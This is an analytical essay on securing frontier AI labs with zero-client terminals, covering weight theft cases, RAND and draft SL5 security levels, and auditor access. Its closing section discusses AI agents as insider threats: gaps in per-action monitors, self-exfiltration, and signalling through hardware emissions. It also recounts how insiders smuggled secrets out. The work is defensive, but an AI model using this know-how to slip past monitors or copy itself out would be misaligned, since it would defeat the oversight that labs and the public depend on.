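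The other three labs have mostly published goals rather than methods. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for stronger security as models gain dangerous abilities, and measures that security on a scale from the research organization RAND. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would limit access to a high-risk model to a small number of people. Meta also released the weights of its Llama models, so theft of those weights was not a concern. xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* aimed to protect critical model information from motivated thieves without state backing.

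In the same month as that framework, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his company laptop to a personal storage system. If the allegation is true, an xAI engineer could keep confidential files on a laptop in 2025 and move them to a system the company did not control.

### Linwei Ding's notes

The best documented theft of AI secrets also went through a company laptop. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, had access to confidential material about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains large models. According to the federal indictment, he copied text from Google's source files into Apple's Notes program on his Google-issued MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The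 uploads started in May 2022 and continued for about a year.

Google questioned Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He said he had uploaded them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. Google searched his earlier network activity only after that, and found the year of uploads. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Miller reported that a judge sentenced him in September to one day less than a year.

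Thiergart told her audience that a Google engineer had walked "out the front door" with over 500 documents. She probably meant Ding, but he did not take the documents out that way, so a bag search at the door would have found nothing.

With a zero client, Ding would have had no notes program or disk at his desk, but like Aleynikov he could have followed the same steps on a remote desktop with web access. To stop him, Google would have had to block the computer that displayed the source files from reaching personal cloud accounts. That is a little harder for Google than for most companies because it sells the cloud service he used and its staff need to reach it, so a filter would have to tell personal accounts from company ones. Google could apply such a filter to laptops too.

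A terminal would also have helped by forcing every upload to leave from the company's own servers, so a thief could not avoid leaving records. An employee can take home a laptop with the notes on it and upload them over a network the company does not monitor. There were records of Ding's uploads because he used Google's network.

### What RAND recommended in 2024

Most proposals for protecting weights start from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. In Thiergart's summary, a lab at Security Level 1 can resist amateurs, one at Level 3 can resist cybercrime groups and insiders, and one at Level 5 can resist a state that has made it a priority target. She estimated that most frontier labs were finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3, that a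 few might have reached parts of Level 4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that no lab states its level publicly. The task force's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier AI organizations falls short of Level 5.

RAND advised every frontier lab to gather all copies of its weights onto a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. It also recommended insider threat programs, outside teams that try to break in, and tighter control of the software through which staff use a model. For the highest security levels, it added completely isolated networks for work on weights and physical limits on how much data can leave those networks.

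The first of these recommendations rules out storing weights on laptops, but it doesn't require terminals, because a researcher can use an ordinary laptop to query a model on a server without holding a copy of it. RAND was concerned with weights, so a lab could follow its advice on them completely and still leave research code on hundreds of portable disks.

### The draft standard for Security Level 5

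*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the top security level. Version 0.1, a draft, came out in March 2026. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. It is mainly intended for a lab whose AI systems are close to doing all of its AI research. The task force behind the draft wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch on this level of security within six months of deciding to.

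Lab security staff helped shape the draft. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, with a note that being listed does not mean endorsement. Taking part did not commit any lab to the plan.

The draft divides a lab into three zones:

| Zone | What it holds | How people work there | What can leave |
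|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Protected weights, and the machines that train, run, adjust or look inside the models | They submit code, which runs only after testing and signing | Data up to a limit set in hardware; anything larger on encrypted disks |
| Rest of the isolated network | Research code, lower-risk models, experiments that AI systems write and run | They can try out new code quickly, inside confined machines | No network connection to the outside |
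| Black Zone | Systems with no network path to protected information | As in any office | Outside the draft's limits |

The first two zones may exist only in Red Zones, which are rooms that meet some of the government's rules for SCIFs. A Red Zone has soundproof walls and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are banned. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Thiergart had argued in her talk that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert to be near a data center. Under the draft, a lab can build a Red Zone in a San Francisco office and link it to a data center elsewhere.

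The draft calls the whole network "air-gapped", but the links between a lab's sites cross long distances, so two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each link. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such links can withstand attacks by a state.

Staffing a Red Zone looks harder than building one. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, and only people at the top level may enter without an escort. Two authorized people must be present at all times. The top level is meant for the custodians of the weights, who should be few, but every desk connected to the isolated network has to be in a Red Zone. Read literally, the rules would require each researcher to have the custodians' clearance or a custodian to escort them all day. This may be unintended, and a later version could fix it by setting looser entry rules for rooms that contain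 only desks.

The company's own security chief would approve each room, whereas a government official approves a SCIF. The draft raises the question of whether self-approval offers any real assurance. One reason for doubt is that at least one person at Los Alamos approved their own security decisions before the 2006 theft.

### No interactive coding near the weights

Researchers usually work interactively, typing a command, looking at the result and typing the next one. The draft prohibits this inside a weight enclave. Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs, and the machines block unsigned code. The rule covers people who study a model's internal workings as well as those who train it, because both need direct access to the weights.

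A thief who has taken over a researcher's account therefore could not simply log in and copy files. Terminals would also have little use inside an enclave, since under the rule nobody is supposed to type at a machine there. A lab that followed the draft would put its terminals on desks in the wider network, where people write code and read results.

The second barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. It is meant to hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. The draft lets each lab choose the limit. At 1 megabit per second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, and only if all legitimate traffic stopped.

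Remote desktops work poorly under such a limit. By Intel's figures, a screen showing ordinary office work needs up to 500 kilobits per second. If 100 people viewed desktops running inside the enclave, the limit would have to allow 50 megabits per second, and at that rate someone could copy out the same weights in under two days, so the desktops would need to run outside the enclave. The draft suggests other ways to save capacity, such as summarizing results before they leave and removing the model's written-out reasoning from its answers.

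The limit works only if the weights are much larger than everything that has to come out, as the authors acknowledge. It does not stop the theft of a research idea, which Thiergart described as much harder to protect because it may be only a couple of lines of code. Under the draft, a lab can choose which SCIF rules to apply based on whether it is worried only about weights and encryption keys or also about stolen ideas and sabotage.

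An enclave must fit in a single facility and cannot have a network connection to another enclave, so large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. A lab that trains one model at several sites might have to send disks every day. Removable media would then return at the most sensitive point, and someone would have to count the disks, a task familiar to people who worked at Los Alamos.

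### Why the draft has no rule for terminals

The March draft adapts 43 security controls from NIST's catalogue, but not SC-25, which covers thin nodes, or SC-41, which covers access to ports. The only rules that apply directly to the desk cover the room around it and ban wireless and conferencing equipment. An ordinary PC with a disk and working USB ports would meet every requirement in this version, as long as it used a cable instead of a wireless connection.

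The paper's first version covers only measures that a lab must start years ahead, such as buildings, chip features and staff vetting, so the omission of terminals does not mean they were considered and rejected. A lab can buy terminals in far less time than it can put up a shielded building. According to the paper, a lab will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which are to be mapped later.

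That reasoning only partly holds for a research organization. Buying terminals is quick, but moving scientists onto them took Los Alamos about four years, much of it spent on servers, graphics and exceptions. A lab that has to put Level 5 in place within six months would need to start that work before deciding to do so.

The plan had changed little by the summer. A web copy of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated June 4, 2026, still has 43 controls, in as many families as before. Its *About* page gives the version as 0.1. The sections on security architecture and the limit on outgoing data match the March text. SC-25 could have replaced another control without changing the total, but that is unlikely. The promised mapping may not add it either, because the task force plans to build on frameworks that include the government's FedRAMP High baseline for cloud services.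 That baseline derives from NIST's high-impact baseline, which omits SC-25.

### Terminals for outside auditors

Labs also have to decide what access to give outsiders. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test models for dangerous abilities, and some tests require more than asking the model questions. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a standoff in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It received financial support from Google, one of the developers concerned.

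A locked-down terminal is one way to let outside auditors study a lab's systems closely without letting them take copies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) proposes something close to this, with auditors working in a secure environment on the developer's premises. American courts already use a similar arrangement for rival companies' secrets, even though each side has a strong motive to take the other's. The federal court in northern California offers a model order for patent cases that lets the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet connection and no copying to removable media.

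Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories. The table shows how a terminal would affect each one, assuming that the lab blocks the terminal's ports and any copying out of the session. These are judgements based on the terminal's design, because nobody has published a trial.

| Danger | Would a terminal help? |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Yes, against copying to the auditor's own device |
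| Accidental exposure | Yes: the auditor has no laptop full of results to lose |
| Stolen login details | Partly: a password is worth less if it works only from one room |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Partly: no files stay behind, but someone still has to close the account |
| Rebuilding a model's abilities from what the auditor sees | Partly: bulk answers stay on the server, but insights can leave in someone's head |
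| Tampering with the model | No, if the audit involves changing it |
| Getting around the model's safeguards | No: finding such methods is often the auditor's job, and one may fit in a sentence |

Terminals would matter most for the deepest audits, in which an evaluator examines the model's weights or internal activity. An evaluator who only sends the model questions never receives the weights and can usually work over an ordinary connection. The draft standard's ban on interactive coding would also restrict deep audits, and an auditor at Level 5 would have to submit code to the lab being audited for approval.

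The main objection to the arrangement is that the auditor may not be independent. If the lab owns the terminal and the server behind it, the lab can record everything the auditor types, including test questions the auditor wants to keep secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them. The lab could also delay or refuse the auditor's software on security grounds. A neutral host could run the servers, but the lab would have to trust a third party with its weights. An easier compromise is for the lab to keep the weights and the auditor to keep the test questions on a separate machine, with an agreed record of what passes between them, though each side would have to trust what the other reports about its own machine.

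## Would zero clients work at a frontier AI lab?

Most research staff at a frontier AI lab could probably do their jobs from zero clients, because the heavy computing already happens in a data center and they mostly write code and read results at their desks. But the terminals would protect a lab's weights much better than its ideas, and they would have no effect on the AI agents that now work alongside the staff. No lab has published a trial, so this judgement depends on how closely a lab resembles the organizations that have used terminals for years.

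| | Classified networks | Trading firms | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | Reports, plans and weapons designs, many of them short | Trading code, models and strategies | Weights of about a terabyte, plus code and research ideas |
| What staff do all day | Read and write reports; at the nuclear laboratories, run simulations | Watch prices and trade; programmers write code | Write and review code, start training runs, read results |
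| Need for the internet | Low for classified work | High for programmers; traders mainly need price feeds | High: papers, open-source code, training data, customers |
| Power over staff | Clearances, searches, long prison terms | Contracts, monitoring, short prison terms | The same as trading firms, with many staff from abroad |
| Who else acts on the network | Contractors | Automated trading programs | Tens of thousands of AI agents at one lab, and outside evaluators |

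Terminals suit the daily work of AI researchers, who mostly look at text and line charts. Even a cheap terminal displays these well, so researchers don't need the physicists' fast 3D graphics or the traders' special keyboards. Their work is also shifting from writing code to checking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Reviewing is mostly reading, which suits a terminal, but a slow display would delay the step that already limits the pace of the work.

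The need for the internet is a bigger obstacle. AI researchers use it to read new papers, download open-source code and collect training data, while a weapons designer can work all day without it. Schneier (2013) pointed out in *Air Gaps* that people who isolate a computer still want to move files on and off it, and that every transfer gives an attacker an opening. The agent.btz malware entered isolated US military networks on removable media, and Stuxnet, a US and Israeli program, reached Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz the same way.

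Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and have people review what the screening flags. The screening looks for ordinary malware and for text or code planted to corrupt a model. They acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

A lab could put a second, internet-only terminal on each desk for everyday browsing, as defense offices do. The isolated network would need its own copies of the open-source libraries the lab uses, and someone to update them.

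The government also has far more power over its staff. It investigates people before granting a clearance, and it can prosecute them under laws written to protect government secrets. Chelsea Manning was sentenced to 35 years and Jack Teixeira to 15, while Linwei Ding got less than a year for stealing Google's AI secrets. A lab can search bags at the door as a condition of employment, but an employee who objects can resign and join a rival, and California generally won't enforce a contract that forbids this.

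Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the clearance system. Every employee would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's own questionnaire, and the lab would screen everyone again every 13 to 18 months. Staff at the third of the five sensitivity levels and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth level and above would also have to sit for interviews and give notice of travel. They concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that a lab may need the government's help. They also leave open whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring they want.

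This weakness is a reason for a lab to rely more on equipment than the government does. The threat of long prison terms gives an agency some protection even where its computers are badly set up, but a lab has little other protection if its technical controls fail.

### What fits on paper or in someone's head

The size of a secret largely determines which thefts a terminal can stop. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and a very dense printout fits 5,000 bytes on a page. Printing the weights would take 200 million pages and, at 100 pages a minute, almost four years. Compressing them to half their size would still leave 100 million pages.

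Now suppose the thief wants 10,000 lines of training code, which would fill 200 pages at 50 lines to a page. Samarth Agrawal printed five times as much at Société Générale on one Saturday. Photographing the code from a screen, a page at a time, would take about 17 minutes at five seconds a picture. Copying it all by hand would take about 67 hours, at 40 characters to a line and 100 characters a minute, so a thief with a notepad would take only the important parts.

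A new training method may need no paper at all, because the person who knows it can explain it from memory.

| Secret | Size | Pages | Time to leave over a 1-megabit-per-second link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 200 million | About 93 days |
| 10,000 lines of code | 400 kilobytes | 200 | About 3 seconds |
| A training method | A few kilobytes, if written down | One or two | A fraction of a second |

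The last column assumes that a lab sets the draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data at 1 megabit per second.

Secrets have left classified networks on paper, as with Teixeira's printouts and the notepad that Nathan Laatsch allegedly filled. Paper could not carry a model's weights, but it could carry a research memo or a critical piece of code. A lab that blocks every port on every desk would therefore remove most of the risk that staff at their desks pose to its weights, but much less of the risk they pose to its ideas.

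Labs have begun to keep their ideas secret, even from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

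Stolen code is also easier to use than it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce published research using the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. Research code inside a lab is probably messier than published code, but a thief with a good model may no longer need help from the person who wrote the code.

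Losing the weights can be at least as bad as losing an idea. A thief can run a stolen model at once, but would still have to pay for chips and data to use a stolen training method. A rival lab or a state with its own data centers would gain a great deal from the method, while a criminal group would probably gain more from the weights.

### Who could work from a terminal?

Pretraining researchers, who run the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, would lose little at their desks. Their training jobs already run on thousands of chips in another building, and they follow them through logs and charts. But they would lose the ability to work remotely. When a training run fails overnight, an engineer with a laptop can often restart it from home. Under the draft SL5 rules, the engineer would have to travel to a secure room, so a lab would need a night shift there, as an air operations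 center has. Researchers also could no longer run small experiments on their own machines, though the lab could give them a server for that.

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, would have a harder time. The terminal itself would cause little trouble, but the draft's ban on interactive coding near the weights would cover much of their work. Their results are also large. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word it reads, a full record of one word takes up 2 megabytes. Sending that record out over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take 16 seconds, and sending the records for a 1,000-word text would take more than four hours.

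These researchers could write and test their tools on lower-risk models in the wider network, then submit finished code that runs on the protected model and returns a summary. That would work for questions they already know how to ask, but it would slow down the exploratory work that some safety research depends on, in which a researcher notices something odd and immediately looks closer.

Product engineers, who build the apps and services that customers use, should mostly keep their laptops. They need the internet to test on real phones and browsers, work with outside cloud services and talk to customers. They rarely need the weights, because they can send requests to a model like any customer. The lab has to make sure their laptops cannot reach research code or training servers. These engineers would lose some contact with the research teams, and might learn about a new model's abilities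 later than they do now.

A harder problem is that paying customers need the models too. The draft's isolated network has no outside connections and supports only internal use of a model, so a lab cannot serve customers from it. In her talk, Thiergart listed as unsolved the question of whether a lab could keep serving its models at all at Level 5. A lab that sells access to its best model has to keep the model's weights on servers that answer requests from the internet, and an intruder can break into one of those servers without going through an employee's terminal.

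System administrators could do nearly all their routine work from terminals, since much of it is typing commands. The lab also has the strongest reason to insist on terminals for this group, because Edward Snowden used an administrator's access and a PC to copy classified files. But administrators need another way in when the terminals fail, because they can't repair a broken connection broker by logging in through it. That emergency route has to bypass the normal controls, so a lab should keep it on a machine in a locked room and require two people to use it together. Administrators could then no longer fix things quickly on their own, and the lab would have to pay for a second person on each shift.

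Executives travel, meet investors and officials, and read documents on their phones. They don't need access to code or weights, so the lab can withhold it. But they also know the lab's plans. An executive who wants to read a research summary on a flight will ask for an exception, and security staff may find it hard to refuse their boss. A lab could give executives short summaries without technical detail and keep the full reports in a secure room.

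All of these groups also use office chat. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack chat messages, to estimate how much of its research Claude does. If so much about the research can be learned from messages, a lab that moves its code onto terminals but leaves the chat app on everyone's phone would still have many of its ideas on devices that people take home. Moving research discussions onto the isolated network would be one of the most unpopular changes, but it may do more to protect ideas than the terminals do.

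A lab could well keep ordinary computers on more than a fifth of its desks, the share that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army planned for, because product engineers alone may exceed a fifth of the staff. Those exceptions would be safer than the ones at the nuclear laboratories, where the people with the most unusual needs often did the most sensitive work.

### Can a lab copy an isolated military network?

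The argument for copying classified networks is that armed forces already have programmers who spend years writing software with no internet connection. The work is slower and less pleasant, but it gets done, and most of these programmers keep their secrets after they leave. If conscripts and junior officers can learn to work this way, well-paid researchers who understand the stakes should be able to as well. A rich lab could also make isolated work much more comfortable than a government does.

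The usual replies concern staff who change jobs, recruitment and speed.

AI researchers take what they know with them when they change companies. Unlike most former soldiers, they can find a lawful employer who will pay them for exactly what they learned in their last job. The line between their general skill and the lab's secrets is also unclear, as the Jane Street case showed. A zero client can't change this, but it can limit departing employees to what they remember, which is a real improvement over letting them leave with the whole code base on a drive.

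On recruitment, Thiergart argued that US clearance procedures are too slow for the industry and that many technical staff are not US citizens, including some in critical positions whom the labs can't replace, though she stressed that her numbers were informal. If she is right, a lab that limited its secure rooms to people who could get clearance would shut out some of its best researchers. She proposed new screening that anyone who wants to work on the American side could pass, whatever their citizenship.

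Requiring researchers to use a terminal is a much smaller demand than requiring a clearance, because it doesn't depend on nationality. Citadel disabled the ports on its computers and restricted access to its code, and still hired highly paid programmers. Labs compete mostly with one another for staff, so a lab that adopted terminals alone could lose researchers to a rival with looser rules, but this wouldn't happen if all the labs adopted them together. Whether many researchers would quit over a terminal is unknown, and a lab could find out by asking a few teams to try it for a month.

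The most serious objection is that zero clients would slow a lab down. Thiergart said that the strict compartments typical of government programs would reduce the industry's productivity too much. Delays are also becoming more harmful. ETV Bharat reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a month of disruption now sets the company back about as much as two months would have then.

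Programmers increasingly depend on AI coding tools, which usually run on someone else's servers, so an isolated network blocks access to them. AI labs have an advantage over armies here because they can install their own models inside their networks. Their staff would still lose other companies' tools unless the lab persuaded each supplier to install a copy, and a fast-growing supplier may not bother.

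Secrecy would also make labs harder to check. McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's report make it harder for others to verify its work. A lab that protects its ideas as tightly as an army protects its plans would give outsiders even less information. This would harm the public more than the lab, so the lab has little reason to take it into account.

Overall, there is a good case for copying the military's equipment. A lab can build the same kind of network, and starting with the teams closest to the weights would avoid most of the harm to recruitment. But a lab can't expect the same discipline from staff who can leave at any time. This is a reason to share the most valuable ideas with fewer people, though Thiergart expects such compartmentalization to be very damaging.

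### Five years or six months?

In 2004 the Energy Department gave its nuclear laboratories five years to remove disks from classified desks, with a final deadline about 53 months after the announcement. The SL5 Task Force wants a lab to be able to switch on its highest level of security within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to start on the buildings, chips and staff vetting years before that decision, so the difference between the two schedules is smaller than it looks.

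Changes to how people work need preparation too. A lab can build a secure room and leave it empty until it's needed, but people get used to a new way of working only by doing it. Researchers have to find out which of their tools fail on a remote desktop, and somebody has to fix or replace each one. To move 2,000 researchers in 26 weeks, a lab would have to move about 77 a week, even if faults caused no delays. The Army spent about five months on its Joint Staff pilot before it started full deployment.

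NNSA reportedly shelved the first diskless plan in 2000 over concerns about morale. A frontier AI lab may face the same objection at a much worse time, when it is close to automating its own research. Staff will then be under the most pressure to move fast, and managers will be least willing to interrupt them.

Starting early makes exceptions much less dangerous. A lab that moves one team this year can let people keep working from home while it looks for a safer arrangement, perhaps small secure offices near their homes. If it waits until a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the weights, its security staff will have no time to experiment and will probably ban home working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures can catch up. A slowdown would be the least disruptive time to move researchers onto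 terminals.

Stopping halfway may be worse than it sounds. NSA's Hawaii site was about halfway through its conversion when Snowden asked for a PC that only displayed a virtual desktop. A partly converted lab has several problems that neither an old nor a finished system has:

- The last few PCs can undo most of the benefit. If 1,900 of 2,000 researchers have terminals and the other 100 can open the same code on laptops, a thief only needs one of the 100.
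- Staff are moving huge numbers of files to the new servers, so a large copy looks like part of the job. Snowden's duties gave him the same cover.
- Security staff have to run two sets of rules and two monitoring systems, and may not be sure which one covers a particular machine.
- People keep their old computer "for now" while they learn the new system, and nobody comes to collect it.

A lab can avoid much of this by converting one secret at a time instead of one floor at a time. It would choose a code base, move everyone with access to it onto terminals, and block all other machines from opening the code on the same day. Other researchers could keep their laptops. Even if the lab stopped the rollout there, that code base would stay protected.

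### Agents have no desk

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code and running experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its main internal platform (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). They almost certainly outnumber the company's employees. Agents run on servers and read files there directly, so a terminal with no ports and no disk does not restrict them.

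Agents also make it easier for a person at a terminal to steal information. Snowden had to write scripts to collect documents. A researcher today could ask an agent to find everything the lab knows about a training method and condense it to one page, which the researcher could memorize or write down. Reading on that scale might once have set off an alarm, but it looks normal when thousands of agents read code all day. A lab could respond by recording which person started each agent and counting the agent's reading as that person's.

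Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring. An automatic check reviews every action before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how many harmful actions passed the check or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

Checking one action at a time can miss a theft made up of many small, permitted steps. According to Mint, Anthropic has a separate system that reviews agents' activity afterwards, partly to catch behavior that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 to people, so which records people see depends on how well the automatic review ranks them.

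Thiergart wants labs to treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat, since a model might try to copy itself out of the data center. Her group's draft standard requires shielded racks inside the weight enclaves, partly because an advanced model might send messages by varying its hardware's electronic emissions. But the group left measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI for a later version.

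The idea behind the zero client applies to agents, even though the device does not. A lab can run each agent on a temporary virtual machine and delete the machine when the task ends, so that no data builds up there for a thief to steal. It can let the machine reach only approved addresses. It can also give each agent only the files its task needs, since an agent fixing a broken test doesn't need to read the recipe for the next model. Limiting file access will be the hardest of these to keep up, because agents are more useful when they can read everything.

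Outside evaluators will soon work on the same systems. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Terminals could keep the evaluators from copying files, but any agents they use to search the lab's records will need the same limits and monitoring as the lab's own agents.
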